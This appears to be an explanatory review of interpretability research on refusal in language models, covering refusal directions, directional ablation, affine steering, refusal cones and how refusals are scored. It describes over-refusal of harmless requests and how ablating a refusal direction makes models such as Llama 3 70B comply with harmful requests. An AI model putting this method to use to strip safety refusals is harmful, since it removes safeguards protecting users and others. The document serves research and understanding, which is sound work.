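# Where refusal lives in a language model: evidence from activation steering and expert deactivation

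## What does it mean to say that refusal is located somewhere?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers turn one into a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, by training it further on conversations. Part of this training teaches the model to decline certain requests, which researchers call refusal. For instance, a chat model will usually refuse to write a phishing email. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have tried to find the part of the network that produces refusals. Several have reported finding it, but whether they did depends partly on what counts as finding it.

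To train a model to refuse, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the network's weights until it tends to produce the refusals (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*). Some developers instead use preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two candidate answers. Neither method specifies where in the network the decision to refuse should happen.

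Safety training also tends to cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests (*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, 2026). Xue and colleagues argue that this happens because the training requests contain harmless wording alongside the harmful content, and the model learns to refuse in response to both. Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also study replies to requests that are incomplete, that exceed the model's abilities, or that treat the model as a person.

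### One request, from text to refusal

When a user sends the request "Write a phishing email that looks as if it came from a bank," software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a chat template, which consists of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The computation at each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The closing markers come after the whole request and just before the reply, so the computation at those markers can draw on the entire request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) focus on these markers in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to learn how the model formulates its response.

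Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which process tokens through a stack of layers. The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Alpaca-7B, a small model studied in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), the list has 4,096 entries. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

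Each of Alpaca-7B's 32 layers has an attention module and a feed-forward network. The attention module contains 32 heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Through attention, the word "phishing" comes to affect the vector at the last marker, many tokens later. The feed-forward network then works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the middle are the outputs of its neurons. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer computes

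new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

Since every step is an addition, the vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier heads and feed-forward networks have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, identifies this additive structure as a main reason why transformers are well suited to such analysis, since a researcher can ask how much each component contributed.

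After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software selects a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again for the next one. Refusals have typical openings, and in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, they generally start with "I", as in "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues found that the probability of this one token separates harmful from harmless requests well.

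In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of a single large one. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to only a few of them.

### Activations, directions and features

An activation is the vector that the network computes at one point for one token, such as the residual stream after the tenth layer at the last template marker. Its individual entries seldom have a clear meaning, because neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts and the design of the residual stream gives no single entry a special role. Researchers therefore study directions, which are vectors of length one that can point anywhere in activation space.

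The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation extends along it. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. With two entries instead of thousands, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If a direction tracks refusal, prompts that the model refuses should have larger projections than prompts that it answers. A refusal direction in the full sense must also affect behaviour, so that removing it lowers refusal and adding it raises refusal. All this assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and cite concepts that models represent in more complicated shapes.

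A researcher who compares refused and answered prompts has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not need that choice. It is a separate network that learns to take activations apart. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of coefficients *z*, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction per coefficient, collected in a matrix *D*, and adds the directions up in the proportions that *z* gives. Training minimises

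‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction and the second is the sum of the coefficients' sizes. A larger λ leaves fewer coefficients active. Each direction, with its coefficient, is a feature. An autoencoder with eight times as many features as the activation has entries would give Alpaca-7B 32,768 of them at a single layer.

The features have no labels, so researchers usually infer a feature's meaning from the passages that activate it most. To find features connected with refusal, Joad and colleagues took the share of correctly refused harmful prompts on which a feature was active and subtracted the share of correctly answered harmless prompts on which it was active. A feature active on 90% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones would score 0.8.

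A high score is a correlation, so researchers usually then change the coefficient and watch the behaviour. If they replace the activation with the decoder's output, they also remove everything the autoencoder failed to capture, and the model may change its answer because of that loss. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner edit that adds only the intended difference: *h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*), where *h* is the original activation, *D* is the decoder, and *z* and *z*′ are the original and altered coefficients.

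Even with clean edits, a "refusal feature" is only a candidate. One concept may split across several features, so switching off one of them would understate the concept's role. A specialised feature may also absorb part of a general one, so that the general feature stays inactive when its concept is present. Many different dictionaries of directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so finding a feature in one of them does not show that the network itself uses it.

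### Four meanings of "refusal lives here"

When a researcher says that refusal is located in a group of neurons, the weakest thing this can mean is that *refusal can be read from this place*. Someone who saw only these neurons' activations could predict whether the model will refuse. Researchers usually show this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, and conclude that a successful probe shows only that refusal is decodable from the layer. The neurons might carry the topic of the request, which was computed in an earlier layer and is correlated with refusal. The probe would succeed even if no later computation used these neurons.

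A researcher may instead mean that *changing this place changes refusal*. To test this, the researcher alters the activations, lets the rest of the computation run, and counts refusals. Activation steering does this by adding or subtracting a vector, and expert deactivation does it by preventing the router from choosing an expert. A positive result shows that the place can be used to control refusal, at least for the prompts and alteration tested.

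The claim that the unaltered model relies on this place goes further. Pulling the handbrake stops a car, but that does not show that the driver used it at the last red light. Similarly, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how an edit to a network can change its answer through a route that is normally inactive.

The strongest reading is that no other place would do as well. Anyone who writes about "the" refusal neurons implies this. Results for another behaviour, truthfulness, cast doubt on such claims. Wang and Veitch tried 24 attention heads one at a time and found five at which an optimised edit worked as well as fine-tuning the entire model, so none of the five could be the sole location of truthfulness.

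Papers do not always distinguish between these meanings. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method supported. They attribute this to the young field's unsettled vocabulary and do not call the findings unreliable. Four terms help make a claim more precise.

A part of a model is necessary for refusal if the model refuses less when that part is removed. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of the behaviour after removal to the behaviour before. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, but only 19 after a researcher silences a group of neurons, the necessity score is 1 − 19/95 = 0.8. Researchers need to compare this score with the scores for random groups of the same size, since silencing enough neurons in any network will disturb it. A low score can also mislead.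 If two groups of neurons can each trigger refusals on their own, silencing one changes nothing, even though the model normally uses both.

Sufficiency has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, used by Barez and colleagues, the part must sustain the behaviour alone. To test this, the researcher replaces the activations everywhere else with neutral reference values and checks whether the model still refuses. In the loose sense, acting on the part only has to cause refusal, as when adding a vector makes a model refuse to list the benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues use the loose sense, which is much easier to meet, when they call their direction "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal.

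Specificity measures how much of an intervention's effect falls on refusal rather than on other behaviours. It is the effect on refusal divided by the sum of the effects on refusal and on a set of comparison behaviours. If silencing a group of neurons lowers the refusal rate by 0.8 and arithmetic accuracy by 0.2, specificity is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The score depends on which comparison behaviours the researcher thought to include.

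A part is unique if no other part passes the same tests. If silencing either of two separate groups of neurons cuts refusals from 95 to 19, neither group is unique. Uniqueness has no simple score, because the researcher would have to search the alternatives and say which kinds count.

Activation patching can test both necessity and loose sufficiency. A researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies activations from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes the two directions of copying. Copying from a harmful prompt into a harmless one shows which activations are enough to cause a refusal, and copying the other way shows which are necessary for it. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions needed to infer a mechanism from such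 results: that the chosen parts include every relevant route, that patching does not activate a dormant one, and that the measured score captures the behaviour in question. The assumption about the score is especially doubtful for refusal.

### How researchers count refusals

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues use a list of twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of them. They also use a score that can be computed without generating a reply. The score is log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the total probability of the tokens that usually open a refusal, and it is positive when a refusal is more likely than not.

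Phrase matching counts a reply as a refusal if it contains the wording of a refusal, and counts every other reply as compliance. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives two examples that the method scores as successful attacks on a model's safeguards: the reply "I think it's illegal to do so", and the string "####". The string is the more serious problem for experiments on a model's internals, because a strong enough edit can damage the model's ability to write, so that it produces noise. Noise contains no refusal wording, so the measured compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, goes up although the model has answered nothing. Phrase matching can also count compliance as refusal, since a reply may open with "I cannot" and then supply the harmful material.

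For this reason many researchers add a judge, a second language model that classifies the reply. Arditi and colleagues pair their phrase list with Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Using both reveals replies that contain neither a stock refusal nor anything harmful. For example, when they asked an altered model for proof that the Earth is flat, the reply began with a cheerful offer to help and then explained that the Earth is round.

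Judge models also make mistakes. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo and colleagues (2025) pushed features in a Llama model far enough to make it unstable, and found that Llama Guard often labelled the resulting nonsense unsafe. Equating "unsafe" with "complied" would have counted that nonsense as compliance. The classifier from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, did better because its instructions exclude irrelevant and harmless output. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) raises the possibility that a judge model may refuse to evaluate harmless requests that sound dangerous, and has people check the results of phrase matching instead.

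Measured compliance rates depend on how refusal is defined. For requests of that kind, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, told their raters to count a reply as compliant if it addresses what the user wanted through explanation, even if the request rests on a false assumption. By that rule, the round-Earth answer would probably count as compliance. Compliance rates from papers with different scorers are therefore hard to compare. Small samples make comparison harder still, because a measured rate of 50% on 100 prompts, a common number in this work, has a standard error of five percentage points.

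Researchers need both harmful and harmless prompts to tell what an edit has done, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate on harmful ones. Ordinary harmless prompts, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college, show whether the edit has damaged the model or made it refuse indiscriminately. Other harmless prompts use the vocabulary of harm, as in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Test sets such as XSTest collect these prompts, which help show whether the model is responding to the wording or to what the user wants.

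Joad and colleagues built a test that distinguishes refusing more often from refusing the right prompts. They assembled 200 prompts in four equal groups: harmful prompts that the unaltered model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, harmless prompts that it refused, and harmless prompts that it answered. The unaltered model therefore handled half of the prompts correctly. They then steered Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, towards refusal along each of eleven directions. Refusal rose to between 92% and 100% on harmful prompts and to between 93% and 100% on harmless ones, so the share of prompts handled correctly stayed at about half. Measuring only the harmful prompts would have made the steering look very successful.

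## How is a refusal direction found and tested?

The claim that refusal has a location in activation space rests largely on a 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues. They reported that, in each of 13 chat models, erasing a single direction from the residual stream made the model answer harmful requests, and adding the same direction made it refuse harmless ones. According to a blog post that preceded the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the team first used activation patching to look for the heads and neurons responsible. They found "the rough outlines of a circuit" but learned little from it, so they turned to the directions that those components add to the residual stream.

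The tools already existed in 2023. Rimsky and colleagues steered Llama 2, a family of Meta models, by adding difference-in-means vectors. Zou and colleagues added a harmfulness direction to another chat model, Vicuna 13B, and this raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points.

### From two sets of prompts to one vector

The 13 models range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and belong to five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Some developers had taught refusal by ordinary fine-tuning and others by preference optimisation, so the result does not depend on one training method. All the models are open, which gives the experiment the access it needs to their activations.

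Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests from four public collections and 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose set. They kept another 32 of each for validation. They ran each model on every training prompt and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each template token that follows the instruction. For each layer and token they then computed

*r* = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

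The difference in means, *r*, is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless prompts. Its length is the distance between the two averages, and dividing *r* by that length gives the unit direction *r̂*. Suppose activations had only three entries, with a harmful average of (4, 5, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1, 1). Then *r* is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and *r̂* is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

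The procedure yields one candidate vector for each layer and token position, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction gives 160. The researchers tested each on the validation prompts, looking for one that lowered refusal when removed, raised it when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible. The chosen vector therefore comes from the layer where these interventions worked best, which is not necessarily the layer that determines whether the model refuses.

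The selection rewards both effects, but the blog post gives some reason to doubt that this explains why one direction produces both. In that earlier version, the team selected the direction only for how well it removed refusals, and adding it still caused refusals.

Averaging works because, over 128 prompts, it mostly cancels differences within a set, such as whether a harmful request concerns malware or fraud. The team also checked the contrast without using the labels. In Gemma 7B, they looked for the direction along which activations varied most. From the middle layers onwards, this direction alone separated harmful from harmless prompts, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference in means.

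The method captures every average difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to refusal. If the harmful prompts ask for tutorials more often, or run longer, *r* will partly encode tutorials or length. The two sets here came from different collections, so *r* probably includes some differences of this kind. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) controlled for this by writing pairs of questions with the same verb and similar length, such as how to capture a person against their will and how to capture precious moments with a camera. Harmful and harmless questions still formed largely separate groups in all eight models they examined, so wording and length cannot account for the whole contrast.

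Even with matched pairs, if a model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, a vector that separates the two sets could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. Some later researchers instead group prompts by whether the model refused or answered them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the average activation over answered prompts from the average over refused prompts, and otherwise follows the 2024 procedure closely. This ties the vector more closely to the model's behaviour, although refused prompts will still tend to be more harmful.

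### Adding the direction and removing it

To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues add the vector at the layer it came from, at every token position:

*x*′ = *x* + *r*.

In the small example, an activation of (2, 1, 5) becomes (5, 5, 5), and its projection onto *r̂* rises from 2 to 7. The average harmless activation, (1, 1, 1), becomes the harmful average, (4, 5, 1). Addition therefore transfers every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including any unrelated to refusal.

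Removal uses directional ablation, which subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

*x*′ = *x* − *r̂*(*r̂* · *x*).

For *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *x* = (2, 1, 5), the projection *r̂* · *x* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from *x* leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose projection is zero. The third entry stays at 5 because the direction has no component there.

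The researchers apply this operation at every token position and twice in every layer, before the attention module and before the feed-forward network. If they applied it only once, any later attention head or feed-forward network could add the removed component back. Applying it everywhere prevents layers from passing information to each other along this direction.

The researchers tested the effect of ablating (removing) the refusal direction on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. After ablation, every model refused less often and Llama Guard 2 labelled far more of the replies unsafe, while scores on most tests of general ability barely changed. For example, Llama 3 70B normally declined to write an article falsely accusing a US president of heroin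 addiction, but it wrote a fluent one after ablation.

The addition test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The unaltered models rarely refused these instructions, but they refused many when the vector was added. When Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, it explained that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". So adding the vector led the model to give danger as a reason for refusing, as well as to produce the opening words of a refusal.

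That reply is at least as consistent with a vector that represents harm as with one that represents refusal. In the blog post, the team writes that "refusal direction" is a convenient name and that the direction might represent harm, danger or something with no clear interpretation. Arditi and colleagues also found the direction in base models, which have not had chat training. Safety training may therefore have connected refusal to a distinction the model had already learned.

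### The neutral point need not be zero

Directional ablation sets every projection to zero, which is a sensible neutral value only if zero means that the concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that this is not guaranteed. Activations often lie far from the origin, and a network's usual level of a behaviour is seldom zero.

In the small example, the harmless average projects to 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4 and the harmful average to 6.4. Ablation sets the projection to zero, slightly below the harmless average, so it does little damage. If the two averages instead projected to −8 and −3, the difference in means would still have length 5, but setting the projection to zero would push an activation past the harmful average and further towards refusal.

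Marshall and colleagues reset the projection to the harmless average instead. With *m* for that average, their edit is

*x*′ = *x* − *r̂*(*r̂* · *x*) + *r̂*(*r̂* · *m*) + α*r*.

The first subtraction is directional ablation. The next term adds back the harmless level, and α sets how much of the difference in means to add on top. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, here the harmless level. With α = 0, the ablated activation (0.8, −0.6, 5) gains only the harmless level, 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), and becomes (1.64, 0.52, 5). With α = 1, it becomes (4.64, 4.52, 5), whose projection onto the refusal direction is 6.4, the harmful average.

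The correction also fixes a problem with plain addition, whose result depends on an activation's starting projection. Adding 5 would move a projection of 6.4 to 11.4 and a projection of 1.4 to 6.4. The affine edit moves both to the value the researcher chose. In Llama 3 8B, setting α = 0 made the model answer both a harmful and a harmless example prompt, and setting α = 1 made it refuse both.

Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten models, with Llama 3 70B judging whether each reply was a refusal. The clearest evidence for the edit came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a running state from token to token and has no attention heads. Plain ablation made it print strings of digits and fragments, but with the affine edit at α = 0 it wrote coherent text and complied. The researchers would have learned little about refusal in this network from plain ablation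 alone, because zero was a poor value for its activations along the refusal direction.

Control was still imperfect. If the projection alone determined refusal, harmful and harmless prompts would be refused at equal rates for the same α. In Llama 3 8B, the rates were close only when α was somewhat below zero or above one. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vector may be slightly wrong or that the edit may leave some information about refusal behind. A more elaborate method for erasing a concept did not help and often made the results worse.

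### Necessary for which refusals?

Arditi and colleagues call their direction necessary for refusal because models refuse much less without it, but their evidence concerns refusals of harmful requests. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from such refusals, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in other categories, such as incomplete or unsupported requests. Even for harmful requests, one direction is not always enough. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating a single direction worked in small Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more.

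A more instructive exception comes from the 2024 paper, in which Arditi and colleagues measured compliance on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without the default system prompts of Llama 2 and Qwen. A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation. Llama 2's contains explicit instructions to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's is short and has none. The tests used a mathematically equivalent form of the ablation.

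| Model | Compliance, unaltered, with system prompt | Compliance, direction removed, with system prompt | Compliance, direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

After the researchers removed the direction, Llama 2 70B with its system prompt still withheld harmful answers to more than 95% of the requests. The Qwen models complied at similar rates with and without their system prompts.

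Arditi and colleagues speculate that the ablation disables the model's trained refusals but not its ability to follow instructions, so Llama 2 can still decline because the system prompt tells it to. Zheng and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea that such prompts don't work by helping a model recognise harm. They tested three safety prompts, including Llama 2's, and found that none made harmful and harmless questions noticeably easier to tell apart inside the models. The prompts moved both kinds of question in similar directions, towards more refusal. Llama 2 refused 4% of their harmless questions without a safety prompt and 21% with its default one.

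The shift that Zheng and colleagues measured usually had some component along the direction in which refusal became more likely, but was not entirely along it. They estimated that direction from refusal rates and at the last layer, so it is not the vector that Arditi and colleagues removed. Ablating *r̂* at every layer and position, including the positions of the system prompt, removes any influence along *r̂*, so whatever still kept Llama 2 from complying must have acted along other directions.

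Whether refusal requires the direction therefore depends on the prompt. Without a system prompt, most of Llama 2's refusals of harmful requests depend on the direction, but an instruction to be safe before the request gives the model another way to refuse. Arditi and colleagues computed their averages on prompts without a system prompt, so there is no particular reason to expect their vector to capture this other way. Repeating the averaging with the system prompt included would help show whether refusal by instruction has its own direction.

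The scoring is a smaller source of doubt, because HarmBench's classifier counts harmful answers, and a model instructed to be safe may give a harmless answer instead of refusing outright. Some of the responses not counted as compliance in the table could be harmless answers of this kind. Either way, a single figure for "refusal after ablation" means little unless the researcher also reports the system prompt, so *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tests each model with no system prompt, a short instruction to refuse and the longer Llama 2 prompt.

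Joshi and colleagues raise a stricter objection to the word "necessary". In their view, calling a part necessary means that the model would have answered a particular request if that part had been missing. An average over 100 requests does not establish that. This experiment can meet the objection more easily than most because the models always chose the most probable next token. A researcher can therefore compare the replies to one request with and without the ablation and attribute any difference to the ablation.

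### Sufficient, and mediated

Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient for refusal only in a loose sense. The rest of the network stays in place and performs most of the computation that turns the added vector into a refusal, including the refusal's invented claims about the dangers of yoga.

"Mediated" in the paper's title means that a harmful request changes the projection onto the refusal direction, and this change affects the reply. The evidence supports both steps in the models tested. But the decision to refuse need not be made at that direction. The direction could carry the result of a computation that many attention heads and feed-forward networks performed earlier, and removing it could still prevent refusals. In the blog post, the team says it does not fully understand how the model computes the direction from the request, or how later layers turn it into the text of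 a refusal.

Ablating the direction at every layer also doesn't show which layer matters. It would remove refusal both in a model where only layer 14 reads the direction and in one where twenty layers each read it a little. The experiment finds a direction in activation space that most of the network shares, which locates refusal much less precisely than identifying a layer or a head would.

Edits at a single layer are more informative. Marshall and colleagues obtained compliance by resetting the projection at one layer, and Arditi and colleagues lowered refusal by subtracting the vector at one layer. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), which applies the method to other languages, states that removing refusal requires ablation across all layers, but these results show that this does not hold for every kind of edit.

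Marshall and colleagues had to choose that layer carefully. The edit worked near the middle of the network, while poorly chosen layers gave either no effect or nonsense. A plausible explanation is that before the middle, the model has not finished computing the projection, so later layers write it again. Well after the middle, other layers may have already acted on it. This would place refusal in a range of layers rather than in a single source layer. Because the researchers chose the layer by reading the outputs, their choice is only a rough guide to where that range begins and ends.

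An edit can also succeed along a direction that has no special role. Lin and Liu's position paper on identification assumptions cites an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues patched what appeared to be the right direction for a known feature and saw the expected change in behaviour. Activating a perpendicular direction in the same small subspace produced the same change, so the first result did not prove that the behaviour depended on that particular direction. To call *r̂* the mediator of refusal, a researcher would need to show that *r̂* works and rule out such alternatives.

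When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the written reasoning can also affect whether it refuses. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They computed a difference in mean activations at the end of the instruction and subtracted it at one layer. When they kept the original chain of thought and regenerated only the final reply, the model complied with 39% of requests at the best layer. Compliance was 70% without any chain of thought, and 94% when the model wrote both the reasoning and the reply under steering.

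Yang and colleagues then took the reasoning that the model had written under steering, placed it before the final reply and switched the steering off. The model still complied with 48% of the requests, so the text alone carried about half of the effect. In this model, the direction seems to act largely by changing the written reasoning, which the model reads when it composes the reply. They tested only one model and did not determine which statements in the reasoning mattered. They also found that a list of stock phrases caught only 36% of the refusals that people had identified in the model's replies, so the simple refusal score that worked for the 2024 models would have badly undercounted refusals here.

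## Is there one refusal direction or several?

Erasing one direction from the activations makes many chat models answer harmful requests. That leaves open whether erasing a different direction would work as well, and whether models use the same direction when they refuse for reasons other than harm. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions that control refusals of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues compared the directions for eleven kinds of refusal.

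### Searching for a direction by its effects

A difference in means comes from comparing prompts, and researchers check its effect on behaviour afterwards. Wollschläger and colleagues start from the effect. They require two properties of a refusal direction:

- *Monotonic scaling.* The more of the direction a researcher adds to the activations, the more likely the model is to refuse. Subtracting it makes refusal less likely.
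- *Surgical ablation.* Ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, and leaves its behaviour on harmless requests as it was.

They turn these properties into a score, with penalties for failing at addition, failing at ablation, and changing the replies to harmless requests. The search starts with a random direction. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how a small change to each entry would affect the score and adjusts the entries to lower it. The model's weights stay fixed.

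When the researchers used only the penalty for adding in Llama 3 8B, ablating the resulting direction made the model comply with about 20% of harmful requests, compared with more than 80% when they also used the penalty for ablating. Adding a direction can therefore cause refusals even if the model does not rely on that direction.

The team ran the search on seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating the optimised direction gave compliance rates between 54% and 80% on JailbreakBench, about the same as the 53% to 80% from ablating the difference in means. When the team instead subtracted each direction at a single layer, the optimised one did better on average.

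### Cones in which every direction works

To look for more than one direction, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for cones. Take the two unit vectors *b*₁ = (1, 0) and *b*₂ = (0, 1). The cone they span contains every combination

λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ at least zero and not both zero.

This is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8), but not (0.6, −0.8), which would need a negative λ₂. Every direction in a refusal cone must have both properties, so (0.6, 0.8) has to control refusal as well as *b*₁ and *b*₂ do. Excluding negative amounts matters because subtracting one refusal direction from another could cancel their effects.

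The search adjusts several perpendicular vectors together and scores both the vectors and random directions in the cone between them. The researchers then drew 256 directions from each finished cone and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

The count of five is approximate because the worst directions in a cone become less effective as dimensions are added. In Gemma 2 2B, they become markedly less effective at the fifth dimension. Larger Qwen2.5 models keep more of their directions effective. The researchers suggest this is because their activations have more entries, with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest. Inducing refusal is evidently an easier test than ablation, since almost every direction could still induce refusal when added, even in cones where many failed the ablation test.

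Some evidence suggests that the directions in a cone are not duplicates. For each request, the team tried several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most successful. With few attempts, this produced more compliance than ablating a single direction and randomly sampling the same number of replies, but the advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew. For some requests, one direction seems to work better than another.

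### Orthogonal directions can still interact

The vectors that span these cones are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. If *r* and *v* are orthogonal unit vectors, ablating *v* leaves the projection onto *r* unchanged:

*r* · (*x* − *v*(*v* · *x*)) = *r* · *x* − (*r* · *v*)(*v* · *x*) = *r* · *x*,

because *r* · *v* is zero. This holds only at the point of the ablation. Suppose a neuron in the next layer responds to *v* and adds its output along *r*. Ablating *v* silences the neuron, so the projection onto *r* falls one layer later. The two directions would then be two stages of one computation.

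Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in practice. They searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, then ablated each in turn and tracked the other through the layers on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either one reduced the other's presence in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one does not change how strongly the activations express the other at any of the layers examined. They measure this with cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones.

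With an extra penalty for violating this condition, the search still found several refusal directions independent of the difference in means and of each other, but they were weaker. The first made the model comply with roughly 36% of requests. Later ones generally produced less compliance, though still much more than random vectors did.

Wollschläger and colleagues also ablated the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. Compliance rose with each direction added, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means alone. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain. They conclude that the independent directions belong to distinct refusal mechanisms.

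### One decision can have several inputs

The results are also compatible with a single decision that adds up several inputs. For example, a model with two-entry activations might refuse whenever the entries sum to more than 2.5. A harmful request gives (2, 1), whose sum is 3, and a harmless one gives (0.5, 0.5), whose sum is 1. Ablating *b*₁ from the harmful activation leaves (0, 1), ablating *b*₂ leaves (2, 0), and ablating (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6). All three sums are below 2.5, so the model answers. Adding two units of any of these directions to the harmless activation raises its sum to 3 or more, so the model refuses.

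Every direction in the quarter-plane passes both tests, yet whether this model refuses depends on one quantity, which is proportional to the projection onto a single direction, (0.71, 0.71). The example also reproduces the result for joint ablation. If one harmful request gives (4, 1) and another gives (1, 4), ablating *b*₁ removes the refusal only for the first, and ablating *b*₂ only for the second. Ablating both directions removes both refusals, and so does ablating (0.71, 0.71) alone.

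Real models may not work like this. But the example shows that a cone, even one spanned by independent directions, establishes only that several directions can influence the decision to refuse, not that the model has several ways of making it. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to determine what information the later layers take from these directions and whether they combine it before the refusal begins.

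A more basic doubt is whether the model normally uses these directions at all. Gradient descent searches for any direction that works, and optimised edits can succeed even at places chosen at random. Ablation partly addresses this doubt, because it can only work if the activations have some component along these directions. But that component might be equally large for harmful and harmless requests, in which case it would carry no information about whether to refuse.

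Wollschläger and colleagues found that text can reach the first independent direction. They appended strings of text to a harmful request, and these strings greatly reduced the direction's presence in the activations. Because the researchers had optimised the strings to do this, the test provides little evidence about whether ordinary requests differ along the direction.

Another problem is that the team used the original difference-in-means direction to generate the target replies for training, ablating it to get answers and adding it to get refusals. The search therefore trained each new direction to reproduce effects of the old one. This could make the directions look more alike in their effects than they are, and it could hide mechanisms that the original direction does not affect. The researchers acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may limit the search.

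### A method without those targets

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, by Winninger, provides a check because its method needs no target replies. The method trains a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by the activations they produce, then takes the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The prompts come in pairs with similar wording and in four languages, which reduces the influence of topic and phrasing.

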